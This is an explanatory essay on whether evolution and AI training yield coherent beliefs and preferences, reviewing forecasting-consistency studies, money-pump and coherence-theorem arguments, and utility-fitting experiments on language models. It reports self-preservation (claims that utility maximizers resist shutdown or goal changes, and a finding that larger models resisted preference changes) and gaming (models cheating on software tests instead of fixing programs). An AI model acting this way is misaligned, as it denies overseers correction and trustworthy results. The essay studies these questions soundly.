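Selection can also favour a strategy that looks bad for the individual. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* studies cases in which a choice that is irrational for an individual may not be irrational for the population. Suppose each bird breeds once, and three years in four are dry. In a dry year, each bird that nests by the river leaves three chicks, and each bird that nests on the hill leaves none. In a wet year, the results are reversed. On average, a bird leaves 2.25 chicks if it nests by the river and 0.75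 if it nests on the hill.

But if a whole family always nests by the river, it dies out in the first wet year. If each member nests there with a 75% chance, the family grows to 2.25 times its size in a dry year and shrinks to 0.75 times its size in a wet one. After three dry years and one wet year, it is about 8.5 times its original size. Selection therefore favours birds that choose partly at random. A bird that maximized its own expected number of chicks would always nest by the river, because choosing at random gives fewer chicks on average.

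In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha wrote that treating an evolved organism as an agent with one goal requires "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to the same overall goal. A cheetah's eyes, legs and claws all help it catch prey, which helps it survive and reproduce. Its genes mostly benefit from the same things because they reach the next generation through the same cubs.

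This isn't true of every gene. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype, which they pass on to about 90% of their offspring instead of the usual half. It spreads even though males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. Its effects on sperm help it at the expense of the mouse's other genes, so these effects don't serve the same goal as the mouse's other traits. Okasha's condition is therefore a matter of degree, and most organisms meet it fairly well.

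Evolving by natural selection doesn't give an organism a single goal in its own mind. Joe's taste for sweet food and his concern for his health may both have evolved because they helped his ancestors leave descendants. But he doesn't choose his lunch by counting descendants, and a cafeteria with unlimited cake is very different from the places where those feelings evolved. Selection could have given him both feelings without determining how much health he would give up for a slice of cake.

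## Does training AI for accurate prediction make its beliefs coherent?

Natural selection acts on an animal's beliefs only through its behavior, but an AI developer can reward a forecast directly for being accurate. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write text, can answer thousands of questions about future events. The developer scores the answers for accuracy and adjusts the model to make answers like the better-scoring ones more likely. If accuracy requires coherence, this training should make the model's probabilities coherent even if nobody rewards coherence directly.

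Some models already forecast well. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, write that groups of models rival groups of people at forecasting. The studies they cite date from 2024 and 2025, so the models tested are older than those in use now.

### What a perfect score requires

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of p, and the event's actual chance, given all the information the model has, is q. Its expected squared error is:

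Expected error = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The first term is 0 only if p equals q, and no forecaster with the same information can reduce the second. A model with the best possible average score on both events must therefore assign q to rain and 1 − q to no rain, which add up to 100%. Forecasts with the best possible average score on any set of related events must likewise obey the rules of probability, because the events' actual chances do.

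This argument covers only the questions that developers ask and score. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that standard training scores each answer separately. A model that is asked about rain but never about dry weather is not penalized for giving dry weather an absurd probability. They accept that training on single answers can still produce consistency across questions, but only if the data follow regular patterns, the model is flexible enough to learn them, and the data cover enough related cases.

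The choice of training questions can even make a model less coherent. Suppose a developer turns news stories into yes-or-no questions, 70% of which have the answer yes because newspapers mostly report things that happened. If a model has no information about a particular bill, its best answer to "Will the bill pass?" is 70%, and so is its best answer to "Will the bill fail?" These add up to 140%, even though the scoring rule is proper. If the developer included both versions of every question, exactly half the answers would be yes and the problem would disappear. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues encountered this bias when they made questions from news articles for *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), and they changed names and other details to get more questions with the answer no.

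Scoring a model on both an event and its negation may still put only weak pressure on it to be coherent. Suppose rain has a 30% chance, and a model gives rain 32% and no rain 72%. These obviously conflict, since they add up to 104%. But each forecast is only two points too high, which adds just 0.0004 to its expected squared error, and luck affects the score much more than that. A developer would need about 8,400 independent questions like this for the average advantage of saying 30% over 32% to reach two standard errors. Training can correct errors this small, but it needs a lot of data.

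### Traders who can bet on any connection

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an ideal case in which pressure towards coherence comes from every direction. A reasoner gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The probabilities act as prices. A share in a statement with a probability of 40% costs 40 cents, and it is worth $1 if the statement is true.

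Traders can buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if there is a limit to how much he could lose but no limit to how much he could gain. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can exploit her with a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast.

Suppose the reasoner prices two statements at 40 and 30 cents, and the statement that at least one of them is true at 80 cents. Once there is a proof that the two can't both be true, a trader can buy the first two for 70 cents, sell the third for 80, and keep 10 cents whichever statements are true. If the reasoner never corrected her prices, the trader could repeat this every day and gain without limit. A logical inductor's price for the third statement must therefore move towards the sum of its prices for the first two. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices settle down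 over time and that the final prices obey all the rules of probability, and they give an algorithm that produces such prices.

Unlike a reasoner who obeys the standard axioms, a logical inductor can be 95% sure of a theorem before it has a proof. It also learns from patterns. If it finds no better way to predict the distant digits of π, it will eventually assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that any particular one is a 7.

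This shows that resistance to exploitation can lead to coherence, but we can infer little from it about any real model. Coherence is guaranteed only in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no useful bound on how long it takes to get close. They call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The traders can also bet on any combination of statements, whereas ordinary training scores a model only on the questions its developer collected.

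### Betting against 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar measured how coherent current models are by asking them about stock prices. They drew 50 dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date, for 100 cases in total. In each case, the model saw the stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and above 1. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as a return between −1 and 1. They asked about each event in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

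They then measured incoherence in the same way as for Clara, by the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. The trader's profit in each of the four ranges is the sum of the stakes, each multiplied by a known number. A standard method called linear programming can therefore find the stakes that make the smallest of the four profits as large as possible.

In one case, a model gave 40% to a return from −1 to 0, 38.33% to a return from 0 to 1, and 81.67% to a return from −1 to 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to only 78.33%. A trader could exploit this if the model's probabilities set the prices of tickets that pay $1 when an event happens. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events for 26.11 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the last one for 27.22 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the trader keeps about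 1.11 cents. This number also measures the distance from coherence, because all 14 of the model's answers could be made coherent without changing any of them by more than 1.11 percentage points.

The 15 models included recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. (Clara's bookmaker made 5 cents.) The models' accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Even so, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

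That correlation probably overstates how well coherence would predict accuracy elsewhere. Nobody can predict a stock's next daily return well. If returns followed a bell curve with the same spread as before, a forecaster who knew only that would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. Most of the differences between models may therefore come from avoidable errors. Random errors of about 10 percentage points in a model's answers would add 0.01 to its Brier score, about half the gap between the best and worst models, and would also make the answers incoherent. Because the coherence and accuracy scores come from the same answers, such errors produce a correlation even among models that know the same amount about stocks.

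Some models may also have been trained on the outcomes. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the first date in the sample, but the training data of several other models extend past the last date. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent, which would strengthen the correlation. Andrews and Sarkar reduced this risk by withholding the names of the stocks.

### Why the same model can be coherent or incoherent

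In further tests of GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found that the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero when they asked about all 14 events in one message. Asking about an event together with its opposite also helped. The model can therefore give coherent answers when asked related questions together, but often doesn't when asked each one separately.

Irrelevant remarks made the model less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. In one of the worst, the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. If a remark like this pulls every answer towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite will both move towards 70%, and their sum towards 140%. The model also became less coherent when the user mentioned that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%.

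Random variation explains little of this incoherence. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging repeated answers helped only slightly. The noise in Laura's estimates, by contrast, would shrink if she averaged many of them. The model's errors seem to depend on a question's wording and context.

Connections across stocks or days created more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks' returns on the same day, the guaranteed profit rose by about a quarter of a cent per dollar. Sets of the same size also produced more incoherence when their events were more closely related, so the increase wasn't just due to asking more questions.

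### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy on a wider range of topics. They used models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took questions from prediction websites and news articles. They tested whether the models' forecasts followed ten rules of probability. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a market where profits depend on the logarithms of the probabilities. That profit is about 0.01 if the model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening.

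In this market, the trader's profit equals the guaranteed gain in accuracy from correcting the forecasts, if accuracy is measured by the logarithm of the probability the forecasts gave to what happened. The Dutch book and the accuracy argument therefore give the same measure of incoherence.

The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with the Brier score across models. A positive number means that less consistent models made larger errors.

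| Rule | Questions from prediction websites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The simplest rule gave conflicting results, but the rule about conditional probabilities tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. General ability probably explains part of the link, because the models' error rates on a broad knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The sample was small, and Paleka and colleagues left out models with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

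They also tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. For each question, their program asked GPT-4o mini that question and one or more related ones, corrected the answers so that they agreed, and returned the corrected answer to the original question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rule the program enforced, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules.

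This is consistent with the theorem that a coherent correction always improves accuracy, because the theorem applies to the related answers as a set, and the program kept only one of them. Suppose a model gives a bill a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing, and the correction changes these to about 45% and 55%. If the bill passes, the second answer improves by more than the first gets worse, but the program reports only the first.

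### Training on outcomes alone

The most direct evidence about selection comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast news events, without rewarding consistency, and then tested whether it had also become more consistent.

Other language models turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 short-answer questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made the responses with higher rewards more likely.

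On the short-answer questions, each response contained an answer and a probability q that it was right. The reward was 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p + 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its honest probability. The extra 1 for a right answer encourages it to guess. Without it, an answer with a 10% chance of being right would get an average reward of only 0.01, barely more than the 0 for saying "Unknown" with q = 0. A model trained without the extra 1 said "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

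The training clearly improved the forecasts. On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier-type score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is much larger. Its consistency improved less evenly. Chandak and colleagues used questions from Paleka's team about events up to 2028, and measured violations by the trader's profit:

| Rule | Before training | After training | Change |
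|---|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten rules | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

A second measure of inconsistency fell by 4%. The paper's main text reports much larger improvements of 44% and 19%, but the smaller figures are more reliable because they match the averages across the ten separate rules. Even after training, the average violation was more than twice that of a model that assigns a 50% probability to an event and 60% to its opposite.

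Andrews cites this study as a case where training a model on outcomes also made it more consistent, though that wasn't the aim. The total supports him, but the model got worse at the rule for opposites, which is the easiest one to state. One possible reason is that nearly all the training questions asked for a short answer, such as a name, rather than a yes or no. A model that learned to give low probabilities to its guesses might also give low probabilities to both an event and its opposite. In another experiment, Chandak and colleagues found that training only on short-answer questions didn't improve accuracy on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

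The study compared one model before and after training, without a control model or error bars for the consistency results. It can't show whether rewarding accurate forecasts caused the change or whether other training would have had the same effect. A better test would train several copies of a model on outcomes and several others for just as long on something else, such as mathematics. It could also include opposites of some training questions and check whether consistency improves only on topics where the model saw both versions. For now, the evidence suggests that training for accuracy makes a model somewhat more coherent overall, but not on every rule.

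### Using coherence where nobody knows the answer

Developers can also use coherence to find mistakes they couldn't otherwise detect. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes this for systems that outperform the people judging them. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, and anyone can see this before the tournament starts.

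Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. People can't reliably tell whether it has judged a difficult position correctly, but they can check whether its judgments are consistent. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning, so the program's ratings should match. The researchers had it rate 200,000 such positions on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put Black's chance at 0% after that move was played. Being very good at chess had made the program mostly consistent, with rare but serious lapses. It became more consistent when it searched further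 ahead.

Passing one check doesn't mean a model will pass others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the share of serious violations on those pairs fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But it rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. GPT-4 is now an old model, but Paleka's correction program also didn't reliably improve consistency on rules it didn't enforce.

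Andrews suggests using the largest guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. It reflects every way in which a given set of probabilities can conflict, so developers wouldn't have to choose a few rules. They could invent any number of related questions and calculate the penalty without knowing any outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar add that this would reward a model for thinking about related events when it answers a single question, as it seems able to do when it sees all the questions together.

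Pres and colleagues set out a general form for such training:

Training goal = score on known answers + λ × consistency across related answers

The number λ sets the weight on consistency. The first term is essential, because a model can become consistent without learning anything. If it assigns 50% to every question, it passes the tests for opposites and for reworded questions. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No trader could make a Dutch book against him, though his forecasts would be terrible. Training that rewarded only coherence could make a model more like either of these forecasters, since both are easier to imitate than someone who understands the stock market.

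As with the moon landing questions, checks that link three or more answers would catch the model that always answers 50%. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI system look for questions that the first is likely to answer inconsistently. This search would make coherence harder to fake, but it wouldn't catch the forecaster who is certain about stocks, because his answers never conflict.

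Combining the two terms could help with long-range forecasts. A model might learn from outcomes to give good probabilities for events in the next few months, and a penalty for incoherence could then extend some of that knowledge to related questions about 2028. If the model has learned that a peace treaty by December is unlikely, it can't coherently give a high probability to one that takes effect in November. But coherence can spread errors in the same way. If a model, like Nina, wrongly believes that a senator supports a bill, the penalty may spread the mistake to every related forecast. The forecasts will then agree with each other, so a consistency check won't detect the mistake.

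## Does training AI for task success make its preferences coherent?

Developers also train AI models to carry out tasks, such as booking a flight or fixing a program, and reward them for succeeding. Such a model has to choose among actions, so researchers can test its choices for coherence the same way they would test a shopper's. When researchers write that a model "prefers" an option, they usually mean only that the model tends to choose it.

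Some AI researchers expect a sufficiently capable AI to act like an *expected-utility maximizer*. Such an agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose a delivery agent assigns 0 to a late parcel, 10 to one that arrives on time and 12 to an early one. A van is certain to arrive on time, for an average of 10. A motorbike has an 80% chance of being early and a 20% chance of being late, for an average of 9.6, so the agent sends the van.

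### The argument from waste

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in papers from 2007 and 2008 that an AI with circular preferences could pay again and again to end up where it started, like the car buyer in the money pump, losing money it could have spent on something it wanted. An AI that could improve itself would therefore have reason to remove the flaw, and so would its developers. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument, and *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) quotes his claim that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent".

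People who accept this argument often draw the worrying conclusion that an expected-utility maximizer will seek money and power, which help with almost any goal, and will resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change its goals.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

In 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches on the floor is a perfect expected-utility maximizer if we give its exact sequence of twitches a utility of 1 and everything else 0, and it isn't seeking power. The car buyer is coherent too if she most wants to pay three fees and get her first order back. A traveller who flies to Rome and home again also pays to end up where she started, and nobody thinks the airline has exploited her, so the car buyer's preference is less absurd than it sounds.

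*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, accepts that any behaviour is consistent with coherence. To predict anything, we also have to assume that the AI cares more about results, such as how much money it ends up with, than about the path it takes. Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that training justifies this assumption. If developers reward a model for its final bank balance, a version that pays fees for trades that leave it where it started gets a lower score, even if some strange utility function describes its behaviour perfectly.

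Katja Grace argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) that some pressure toward coherence therefore remains. It is clearest in an AI that already pursues certain results, but inconsistently, because each conflict it removes can help it get more of what it pursues. The twitching robot is under no such pressure, because it isn't trying to achieve anything that its twitching prevents.

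### An agent with gaps in its preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in 2023, in *There are no coherence theorems*. He checked the theorems that writers on AI safety often cite to show that an agent will risk a needless loss unless it maximizes expected utility, and found that none of them proves this.

The best known comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximization exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

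- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** It ignores whatever two gambles have in common, which Savage failed to do when he first chose Gambles 1 and 4.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers $30 to $20 and $20 to $10, some gamble between $30 and $10 is exactly as good to it as $20.

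This theorem does not deal with losses. The Dutch book theorem does, but it constrains beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects losses with choices, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. An agent that is indifferent between two $10 notes will choose whichever one comes with an extra dollar. But an agent choosing between a painting and a box of family letters may have no preference, and may still have none if the painting comes with an extra $100. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. An agent with such a gap can't be an expected-utility maximizer.

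Let A be the painting with $100, A− the painting alone, and B the letters. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. A trader offers B for A, and the agent may accept because it has no reason to refuse. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept again. It would then have the painting but be $100 poorer.

Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down A when it took the letters, so it now refuses A− and keeps them. This rule protects it from every money pump that exploits gaps. Thornley also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan ahead. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson used money pumps to defend all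 four axioms, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent.

One reply is that such an agent will look as if it has complete preferences. After it swaps A for B and refuses A−, an observer might think it ranks B first, A second and A− last. But this apparent ranking depends on the order of the offers. If we reset the agent and repeat each choice many times, it may pick B over A about half the time and B over A− about half the time, while always picking A over A−. An expected-utility maximizer that was indifferent between A and B would always pick B over A−.

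Preference gaps can still leave an agent worse off when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent either the painting alone or the letters. If it gets the painting, someone will offer to swap it for the letters. If it gets the letters, someone will offer to swap them for the painting and $100. The agent has no preference in either case, so Thornley's rule allows it to refuse both swaps. Refusing both gives it an even chance of the painting alone or the letters. Accepting both would give it an even chance of the painting with $100 or the letters, which is better.

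An agent that plans before the toss can see this and commit to accepting both offers. It then acts as if it ranked the letters between the painting alone and the painting with $100, so this gap has closed in practice. Training could close gaps in the same way, but only where the training tasks include such offers.

### What the score rewards

Training changes a model through its score, so it favours coherence only where incoherence lowers that score. Roughly:

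Pressure to remove a conflict = how often the conflict matters in training × points lost each time

Suppose a travel-booking model has circular preferences among three airlines. In 990 of every 1,000 training tasks, at most two of them fly the route, so the model can't cycle through all three. In the other ten, it keeps changing its booking, and the fees reduce its score by 30 points out of 100. This lowers its average score by only 0.3 points per task, so training may eventually remove the circular preferences, but will probably fix larger flaws first. If the developer scores only whether the traveller arrives on time, the fees don't affect the score, and training won't push against the circular preferences.

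Incoherence can even raise the score. Suppose users rate a model's answers, and a train lover and a plane lover both ask which is better for the same trip. A model that recommends the train to the first and the plane to the second will get higher ratings than one that gives both the same answer. We could still call it coherent by saying that it maximizes approval, but we could then learn little from its recommendations about whether it would book a train or a plane.

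The score may also differ from real success. A developer who rewards a model for passing software tests may get a model that cheats on the tests instead of fixing the program. In June 2026, METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that vary with how METR counts cheating. Training that rewards cheating could make a model more coherent but less useful, because the model would pursue the score more consistently.

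### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The best-known evidence that models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then gave each event a utility that varies around an average, μ, with variance σ². If the variation follows a bell curve, then:

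Chance of choosing x over y = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If one event has an average utility of 2 and another has an average of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

Fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences also became rarer with size. In the largest models, they appeared in fewer than 1% of the trios of options that Mazeika and colleagues sampled, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

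Coherent preferences can still be bad. The fitted utilities for GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences changed, as we would expect from the argument from waste. However, all these results come from models' answers about what they preferred.

The researchers' method may hide some incoherence. They asked about each pair of options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the option listed first would look indifferent between all of them, even though it reversed its choice whenever the order changed. Requiring an answer of "A" or "B" also hides missing preferences, because a model with no preference must still pick one.

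*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on moral dilemmas at six levels of severity and kept the two orders separate, giving 12 sets of choices per model. The choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 sets, but no model's choices did so in all 12 of its sets. Models followed their ranking decisively, with at least 90% of choices going the same way on each pair, in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

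### Making an option better

A utility function can fit one list of choices well without predicting new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by improving or worsening the events that Mazeika's team had used. Suppose that in the original event, a charity protects 1,000 hectares of forest. A "ladder" of seven versions might run from one hectare to a million. If a model chooses the original over some other event, it should also choose the versions that protect more forest over that other event.

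An AI model wrote the ladders, and 100 passed checks by people and a second model. Ajayi and colleagues then had models compare every version with 30 other events, 20 times per pair. A model passed a test if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 models and settings, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The models usually identified the better version when comparing two from the same ladder, choosing the higher one 97.3% of the time.

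Models usually did better when they could reason before answering, but size didn't reliably help:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The medium-sized GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. The trend across 23 models therefore doesn't hold on every test of coherence, though three sizes from one family are too few to refute it, especially since developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

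A model fails the test for a single small dip, even if it otherwise picks each better version more often than the last. But a model that always picked the option listed first would pass every time, because each version would win exactly half its comparisons. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, yet its choices showed a clear upward trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any model. It may have passed some cases because its choices didn't change as the versions improved, which is reasonable if the other event was far better or far worse than all seven.

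An agent with incomplete preferences could also fail without contradicting itself. If it has no preference between protecting the forest and curing a rare disease, it might choose the forest when 1,000 hectares are at stake and the cure when 10,000 are. The failures show that a single utility function doesn't explain the models' choices, but they don't show whether the models' preferences conflict or are merely incomplete.

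### Axioms, budgets and roles

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. To test transitivity, for example, they asked a model to compare three options: telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and letting someone die, and staying silent and letting someone die. In several model families, models that reasoned before answering broke the axioms less often.

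Part of this improvement may just reflect better arithmetic. In the tests of continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximize their monetary gain. One test offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and varied the chance of winning $30. A model with that instruction should switch to the gamble once the chance passes 50%. Doing so shows that it can calculate an average, but reveals little about what it would prefer without the instruction. In other tasks that gave no such goal, though, reasoning models still tended to maximize expected money.

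Emotional prompts easily changed those preferences. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to act mildly afraid, it refused every gamble. Emotional instructions also made it break the axioms somewhat more often.

Tests with budgets give similar results. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 such a test in 2023, with choices about risk, delayed payments, sharing and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997, higher than people's in comparable experiments. But each choice involved only two goods, and the model faced fairly few budgets. In 2025, Wen found that giving a model a role, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", substantially reduced its consistency.

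Comparisons with people also depend on the design of the test. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from 154 people who each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 were fully consistent, and the average index for the whole group was 0.87. The paper cites evidence that the index is very sensitive to how researchers set up the choices, so GPT-3.5's score on an easier test doesn't show that it was more coherent than these people.

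A model can also have coherent beliefs and coherent preferences but fail to combine them. An agent that gives rain a 90% chance and hates getting wet should take an umbrella if carrying one is easy. Andrews reports that Yamin and colleagues found in 2026 that models' stated probabilities didn't fully explain their decisions.

Studies that call preferences "complete" may be testing different things. Mazeika and colleagues say larger models' preferences are more complete because those models choose more decisively. Tak and colleagues count a preference as complete if the model makes the same choice when they reverse the order of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines its completeness index as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer. A model could do well on all three measures and still have gaps in Thornley's sense. To find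 them, researchers would have to make one option slightly better and see whether that settles the choice.

### Is AI a hot mess?

If training made models pursue goals coherently, a model's errors might go in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias and variance, as Gigerenzer and Brighton did for predictions. Here variance measures how much one model's results differ between attempts, not between samples of data. They defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

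Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time.

Harder tasks need more reasoning, which could explain this. But even among attempts at the same task, errors were much less consistent in the longer attempts, which were about as successful as the shorter ones. Differences between tasks can't explain that result, though a model may have reasoned for longer on attempts where it was already confused. A larger reasoning budget made most models slightly less incoherent, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

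As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors stayed about as inconsistent or became more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models made smaller errors, but bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

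A model can behave less randomly than another even if variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.03, and a larger one has 0.01 for both. The share of error due to variance has doubled from 25% to 50%, although variance has fallen by two thirds. The total error therefore matters as well as the share to someone worried about accidents.

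Hägele and colleagues also say little about what happens when developers reward the wrong thing, because they believe their tasks had sensible targets. They divide bias into a model's failure to pursue the goal it was trained on and the developer's failure to choose the right goal. More capable models should have less of the first kind of bias and less variance, but capability doesn't correct the developer's mistake. The researchers therefore worry that this mistake would become the main source of error. If it did, their analysis implies that a capable AI would consistently pursue the wrong goal.

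### What would separate the predictions

These studies would classify the same model in different ways:

| Study | A model is incoherent if |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | its choices form circles or don't fit a utility function |
| Ajayi and colleagues | it chooses an option less often after the option improves |
| Tak and colleagues | its choices break one of the four axioms |
| Hägele and colleagues | its errors vary from one attempt to the next |

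A model could rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still fail at random when it tries to achieve them, or have circular preferences and make the same mistake every time. The hot-mess study therefore doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, and low rates of circular preferences don't show that a model will pursue a goal steadily through a long task.

If Omohundro and Yudkowsky are right, more capable models will waste less through conflicting choices, even on tasks unlike those in training. Hägele and colleagues predict that when capable models fail at long, difficult tasks, the failures will mostly look like industrial accidents. If Thornley is right, a very capable agent could also keep gaps in its preferences because they don't make it do worse.

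Researchers could test the role of the score by training copies of one model on two versions of the same tasks. One version would deduct points for cycling through the same options, as rebooking fees did in the airline example, and the other wouldn't. They would then test both groups on unfamiliar choices, making some options slightly better to check for gaps in the models' preferences. If both groups became equally coherent, general capability would probably be responsible. If only the penalized group improved, coherence would depend on what the score penalizes. If that group's improvement didn't extend to unfamiliar choices, training would have fixed particular conflicts without producing a coherent agent.

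Researchers could study how capable models fail by running the same long task hundreds of times and recording how each failed attempt ended. Scattered outcomes would look like accidents, but if many failures left the model with more money or wider access to computers than the task required, that would suggest a common unintended goal. The most useful test would be to repeat the experiment with a deliberately flawed score, because it would show whether larger models exploit the flaw more consistently.
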